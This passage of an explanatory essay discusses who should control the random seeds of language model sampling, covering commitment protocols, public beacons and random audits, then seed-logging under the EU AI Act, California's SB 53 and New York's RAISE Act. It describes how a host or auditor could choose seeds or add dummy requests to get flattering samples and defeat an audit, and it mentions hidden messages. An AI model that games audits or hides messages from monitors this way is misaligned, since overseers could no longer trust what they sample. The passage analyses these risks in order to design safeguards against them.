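The auditor could also help the host by accepting several midnight hashes and keeping the one that leads to the most flattering sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor inspects 100, she misses all the bad ones 35% of the time. With five secret attempts, the host has an 88% chance of getting at least one sample with no bad items. Their remedy is to have several independent servers register each commitment under a name agreed in advance. One honest server is enough to prevent a second commitment under that name. The beacon number has to come after the registration, and an honest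 server will refuse a commitment that arrives too late.

The protocol is weakest if the host and the insurer work together. Between them, they know all of the day's seeds by shortly after 9:00. They can't quietly change the standing instructions, but they could insert dummy requests until a customer's question gets a seed they like. Preventing that would require a share that arrives after the question is final. Under the timing rule in Karamuk and colleagues' system, a new beacon number would take three to six seconds, which would be acceptable in a safety test but annoying in a chat.

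### Should the party under examination choose the randomness?

The question of who controls random numbers is older than language models. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* asks how a traveller picked for an airport search could verify that the choice was random. Writing for LSE, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll explains that publishing a lottery's full code doesn't let a reviewer confirm the winner, because she can't recreate the conditions inside the computer that produced the random number.

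For language models, the argument that the party under examination shouldn't choose the randomness has four premises:

1. Different random numbers can lead the same model to give different answers.
2. The party under examination may prefer some of those answers to others.
3. An outsider can't tell from an answer and a matching seed whether someone chose the seed.
4. The parties can draw the seed another way at a reasonable cost.

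Different random numbers can produce different answers wherever the model has a real choice, which excludes temperature zero and highly predictable text. Whether a host prefers one answer to another depends on the situation. It has little reason to care how a chatbot words a greeting, but a lot of money may depend on a safety test or a disputed promise. Outsiders can't tell from a single answer whether someone selected the numbers. Over thousands of answers, statistical tests can expose heavy selection, but Cloudflare's *Inside the Entropy* cautions that such tests can't show that nobody could have predicted the numbers. Most of the disagreement is about whether the cost is reasonable.

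Computing the random numbers takes little time. Song's sampler gives one keyed number to each group of 32 tokens instead of one to each token, then draws a token from the winning group. It slowed a very small model by 3.8% to 7.2%. The extra time was at most 0.31 milliseconds per token, which would be about 1.5% for a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token. Rechecking 1% of the answers would add 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing, because reading an answer is three to five times faster than writing it. The main expense is keeping old models and matching hardware available. Latency is a problem only if each request has to wait for a new beacon number.

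Privacy is a stronger objection, because the regulator has to read the conversations she checks. The host could run the replay on an isolated server and show her only the results, but she would then have to trust that server. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust but take much more computation. It seems reasonable to store only the receipts for most conversations, and to open a conversation when the customer complains or the random sample includes it.

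The protocol could also concentrate power in the regulator. If every host needs her approval before 9:00, she can shut one down by refusing to register it. If she held several companies' watermark keys, a single theft would let the thief forge all their watermarks. Independent registration servers reduce the risk that she blocks a host, and verifiable random functions reduce the risk of theft because the keys never leave the companies.

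Finally, nobody can impose these rules on a person who runs an open model at home, who can choose every random number and delete the records. That is a good reason not to expect the rules to stop hidden messages or unmarked text in general. It is a weaker objection to asking a company for evidence about its own service, and text generated at home wouldn't come with the host's signed receipt.

The argument therefore justifies requiring joint randomness for safety evaluations and for answers that decide someone's money or rights, but not for every chat. In a sensible division, the host would keep the watermark key, the deployer would contribute a nonce and keep the conversations, and the auditor would get receipts and the right to test a random sample. The developer would publish a hash of the weights and a reference sampler, and take no part in the random draws. With a closed model, the developer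 is often also the host, so the auditor would have to replay answers on a server inside the company that the company's engineers can't alter.

### What the law requires companies to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. These logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers follow how it operates. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

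The Act doesn't mention seeds. Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a regulator might argue that a seed is necessary to investigate a harmful answer, but the stored conversation would usually serve the Act's purposes.

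The insurer's chatbot probably isn't high-risk under the Act, which lists AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, not services that answer questions about flood cover. Even for a high-risk system, the host, which has the seeds, may be neither the provider nor the deployer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit and requires a similarly short account. Both laws cover grave events,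 such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model, so a false promise of flood cover wouldn't qualify. Neither law requires a developer to keep seeds or be able to replay an answer.

An insurer that wants its host to keep seeds has to put that in the contract. It should ask the host to keep them for longer than the EU's six months, because a customer may not find out that the chatbot was wrong until she makes a claim, for example after a flood.
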